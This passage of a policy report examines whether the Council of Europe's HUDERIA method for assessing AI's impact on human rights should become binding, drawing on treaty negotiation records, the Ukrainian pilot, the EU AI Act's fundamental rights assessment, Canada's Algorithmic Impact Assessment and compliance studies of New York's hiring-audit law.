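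Leslie and Klymchuk conclude that with enough support, such assessments lead to better products. They do not say how many risks the companies found, what the companies changed or how long the work took. Both have a stake in the project, since Leslie led the original HUDERIA proposal and Klymchuk advises a Ukrainian deputy minister. The pilot began before the CAI adopted the final Methodology, and the companies documented their decisions in a "project summary report", a form from the Turing Institute's stricter design. Their experience may therefore reflect that design as much as the adopted version. Giving the same system to several teams and comparing their ratings would be a more useful test for the dispute over a binding method.

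In August 2025 the ministry added HUDERIA to the expert support available in its AI sandbox, a programme in which companies develop and test products with official guidance. The Council of Europe is now adapting the method for Ukraine in what it calls the first large-scale national application. Its *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* project will produce simplified assessment tools, document templates and an AI-assisted prototype for evaluating systems. The project has not yet reported results.

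## The arguments for and against a binding method, and the evidence

Article 11 of the treaty's first draft, known as the Zero Draft, would have obliged each party to adopt a methodology for assessing how AI affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and would have put the HUDERIA model in an appendix to the treaty. The CAI's Chair explained in the Council of Europe's *Proposal regarding the examination of issues relating to risk and impact assessment* (2022) that an appendix would be easier to revise as AI changed. The Zero Draft went further than CAHAI had recommended. The draft article of December 2023 no longer mentioned HUDERIA.

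Even the Zero Draft would have left states some freedom. The Chair described the methodology as a set of required elements from which each state could build its own model. That is closer to setting minimum content than to prescribing a method, although the methodology also contained procedures.

### Who asked for what

When the CAI discussed the Zero Draft in September 2022, some delegations warned against burdening innovation and suggested "a cautious stance on the binding nature of the individual provisions". Their warning concerned the whole treaty, and the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023) does not name the delegations. The EU had no negotiating mandate yet, so it could only ask questions.

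In November 2022 the Chair, supported by the CAI's Bureau, proposed that the treaty contain a general duty to carry out an assessment with certain defined steps, and that HUDERIA become separate, non-binding guidance. The Chair proposed this because both texts were complex and the treaty was due about a year before HUDERIA. The CAI agreed in January 2023, but "without any prejudice" to the negotiations on the treaty's own assessment rules, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023). Governments could still have written detailed requirements into the treaty after that decision, but they settled on the limited list in Article 16.

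The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation that attended the January meeting, named only one objecting state, Slovakia, in its account of the debate, *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). Slovakia considered it problematic to require HUDERIA for private-sector systems, an objection that does not extend to public bodies. Several other delegations were concerned that nobody had settled who would carry out the assessments or how widely they would apply. Businesses feared a conflict with the EU AI Act.

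Neither ICC nor the CAI's meeting reports identify the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Japan as opponents of a binding HUDERIA. ICC did report that the United States, supported by Canada and the United Kingdom, had proposed limiting the drafting group to potential parties. The CAI kept that arrangement in January despite protests from civil society groups, which could comment on drafts but not attend the drafting sessions.

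Two weeks later, seven of these groups set out their demands in Access Now's *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023). The signatories included AlgorithmWatch, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the Council of Europe's Conference of International NGOs. The groups wanted assessments of public bodies' AI systems to be compulsory and published. They did not mention HUDERIA, and they wanted the treaty to build on CAHAI's paper, in which the HUDERIA model was non-binding.

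*Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights*, by Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, does address HUDERIA directly. It urges the Council of Europe to develop the method with the groups most exposed to harm, such as racialised and disabled people. This recommendation concerns who designs the method, not its legal force.

Governments have since kept to the January 2023 decision. The Council of Europe's *14th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2025) records that in November 2025 delegations supported further work on an online HUDERIA tool but restated the Model's "non-binding and inspirational character". Of these documents, only the Zero Draft contains a proposal to make HUDERIA itself compulsory. The public demand has been for compulsory assessments, which are easier to grant than a compulsory method.

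### Comparability and enforcement

A common method should make assessments easier to compare. When Council of Europe staff and David Leslie of the Turing Institute presented the draft Methodology in January 2023, one of its goals was a uniform approach to identifying and reducing risks. If two countries assessed similar systems for detecting benefit fraud under the same headings, a claimants' association could see whether each government had looked for discrimination.

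The same presenters also gave the main counter-argument, that national authorities need discretion because they know their own circumstances best. The Council of Europe's *11th Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2024) repeats this point as a basis for the design.

National differences matter more for some parts of an assessment than for others. Whether a claimant can appeal depends on national law, but a wrongful suspension rate of 15% for a minority and 0.9% for everyone else means much the same in Norway as in Ukraine. Governments could agree on which facts every assessment must record, even if they don't agree on a procedure. A common procedure would not guarantee comparable ratings, since two teams can follow HUDERIA and rate the same harm differently.

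Enforcement raises a similar problem. With a prescribed method, an inspector could check whether the city had worked through every COBRA list and consulted claimants, but staff can fill in the lists after the city has decided to keep the system. Answers are harder to fake when the rule governs content and requires the city to report error rates by group, claimants' objections and the changes it made in response.

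### Cost and the number of parties

The 2024 pilot gives a rough idea of the time HUDERIA takes. Teams from Andorra, Moldova, the Netherlands, Ukraine, Canada, Israel and Japan attended a one-hour introduction, four three-hour workshops and a feedback session. A team of five would have spent 65 working hours in the introduction and workshops alone. That figure includes training, and the teams were using a draft, so it is not an estimate for a real assessment. But it suggests why a ministry could take on the work more easily than a company with four employees.

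Jordi Ascensi Sala, who represented Andorra on the CAI, suggested at a panel in May 2025 that a shared library of completed cases could reduce the burden (EuroDIG Wiki, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, 2025, automatic transcript). He argued that a small municipality in Andorra probably faces much the same problems as one in Germany. Triage would also spare low-risk systems a full assessment. However, skipping the assessment for systems like the fraud model leaves claimants to bear the consequences of errors.

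At the same panel, Murielle Popa-Fabre, an adviser on AI policy, cited China as evidence that detailed rules need not stop innovation. She said the Chinese standards require developers of generative AI to check for 31 risks, and at least 90% of a model's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable. The Chinese company DeepSeek went through this process and still produced a competitive model. The example is evidence against the claim that any compulsory method would halt development, but it is weak evidence about small companies. Officials can also score a chatbot's answers more easily than the seriousness of losing a benefit.

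A binding method could also affect how many parties join the treaty. Jasper Finke, who headed the German delegation but spoke in a personal capacity, explained on the panel that opening the treaty to countries outside Europe meant accommodating more diverse interests. Negotiators also had only about a year and a half, and specific rules take longer to agree than principles. A compulsory method would probably have kept some signatories from signing, though nobody has shown how many. But making HUDERIA optional has not brought quick ratifications, since only the EU has ratified so far. A separate protocol would avoid part of this dilemma.

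### Overlap with other rules

Many organisations already use another framework. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing a system's impacts. A company that follows these and also falls under the EU AI Act could end up documenting the same risks several times.

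The frameworks are not interchangeable, though. Popa-Fabre noted that NIST's framework and HUDERIA both examine risks in the context where people will use a system, but argued that HUDERIA does more to involve affected people. Civil society groups argued in a joint statement on the website of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) that the ministries working on the AI Act were mainly concerned with the EU's internal market, while those negotiating the treaty were responsible for fundamental rights. That contrast is weaker now, because the EU later added a fundamental rights assessment to the Act.

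An equivalence rule could remove most of the duplication by letting an organisation submit the assessment it already has and add only what is missing. CDNET is preparing a report on how HUDERIA could work alongside other frameworks, according to the Council of Europe's *1st Meeting, Draft Meeting Report* (2026). But if an organisation could comply by adding to a NIST or ISO assessment, the required content would be binding, and HUDERIA would be one way to provide it.

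### Making an unfinished method into law

HUDERIA's missing parts are a temporary obstacle to making it binding, but the method will still need regular revision after they are finished. At the same April 2026 meeting, CDNET was still discussing guidelines for buying AI systems, and it postponed work on templates for documenting an assessment. A treaty could avoid locking these gaps into law by referring to HUDERIA "as updated", but a committee could then change what national authorities have to do without a vote in any parliament.

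The Zero Draft's appendix was meant to ease this problem. But by November 2022, the Chair considered even a non-binding recommendation from the Committee of Ministers "relatively inflexible", because the ministers would have to adopt every update.

Discretion is harder to fix than missing documents. In September 2024 the CAI asked for improvements to the draft's mechanism for calibrating risk. Two months later it adopted a text that made such a mechanism optional. Governments therefore had a chance to agree on a common scale and did not take it. A binding version would require that agreement.

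### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) shows how a legislature can specify what an assessment must contain without prescribing a full method. Article 27 requires users of certain high-risk systems, whom the Act calls deployers, to carry out the assessment. These deployers include public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to set prices for life and health insurance. High-risk systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

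Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how people will oversee the system
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Deployers must submit a completed questionnaire with the notification, using a template that the EU's AI Office is to supply. This template could become the closest EU law comes to a prescribed method. If a data protection assessment already covers some of the content, the FRIA only has to complement it, so the EU has already adopted a form of the equivalence rule.

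The fraud system in the invented city would probably need a FRIA, because the Act treats AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits as high-risk. The city would have to identify the minority as a group at risk if it had reason to expect harm. Article 27 does not expressly require the city to calculate error rates by group or consult claimants, so it could meet the listed requirements and still miss a difference in error rates between groups. Public authorities must include a summary of the findings when they register their use of the system in an EU database, although entries on policing and migration are not public. The Act's list of duties that carry fines of up to €15 million does not include Article 27, which leaves penalties to national law.

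The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but changes to the Act's timetable that year moved the date for these systems to 2 December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. So far, the FRIA is evidence that 27 governments could agree on minimum content, but not that organisations will produce good assessments.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has gone further towards a prescribed method. Since 2020 its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued by the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, has required federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy a covered system. Departments answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation in an online tool, which calculates a score as a percentage of the maximum.

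| Level | Score | Typical effect of the decisions | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person, and the Treasury Board must approve the system |

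Higher levels bring further duties, such as review by outside experts starting at Level II. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%. A system with a raw score of 55% would drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. This may reward good safeguards, but it also gives departments a reason to overstate them. The directive separately requires departments to test data and models for unintended bias.

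Departments must publish the final results on the government's open data portal before the system goes into use. This requirement goes beyond the Framework Convention and lets outsiders check the results.

Canada has turned a risk assessment into enforceable rules, which counters the objection that this can't be done. Its experience is weaker evidence for a binding HUDERIA, because one government wrote the questionnaire for its own departments and can revise it alone. Parties to the treaty would have to agree on every weight and threshold, and many would also have to apply them to companies.

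### Studies of compliance

Published figures suggest that compulsory rules can leave large gaps. In April 2024, Joanna Redden of Western University released a register of 303 automated tools, nearly all of which Canadian federal agencies had used. At the time, the government's portal held fewer than 20 published assessments. These figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because the register includes tools that needed no assessment, either because they make no decisions about people or because they predate the directive. But without an official list of the systems that do need an assessment, the public cannot tell whether a system without a published one is exempt or in breach.

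New York City's Local Law 144 is a better-measured case, though it concerns audits rather than impact assessments. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for race and sex bias each year, publish the results and notify applicants. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found audit results from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

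These low rates do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough to fall under the law, so one that published no audit may use no such tool, consider its tool exempt or be ignoring the rules. The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for fair selection rates between groups, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish.

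Official enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

New York's law is much narrower than HUDERIA, and a hiring company has different incentives from a welfare office. These studies also measure whether organisations published documents, not whether the documents led them to prevent harm, so they cannot show whether HUDERIA would work better or worse if it were compulsory. They are still relevant to HUDERIA's lack of a fixed threshold for a full assessment, because New York's experience shows that a duty is hard to enforce when organisations decide for themselves whether it applies.

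### Voluntary use by companies

If companies already used HUDERIA widely, there would be less need to compel them and more evidence about its costs. The Council of Europe (2025) intends it for public and private actors, but the clearest documented company use is still the Ukrainian pilot. In April 2026 several organisations seeking observer status at CDNET told the committee they use, implement or draw inspiration from HUDERIA. The applicants were civil society organisations rather than AI developers, and the meeting report does not identify those organisations or describe what they did.

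The Council of Europe has also invited practitioners to discuss the method. It planned a meeting of 20 to 25 technical experts for June 2025, announced in *AI Risk and Impact Assessment*, and held a second in February 2026 under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who said what. The rule may encourage candour, but it also prevents outsiders from learning which companies found HUDERIA workable. *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement* (Daws, 2026) reports that the organisations signed a general agreement in October 2026 to cooperate on human rights and AI, but this is not evidence that Microsoft assesses its own products with HUDERIA.
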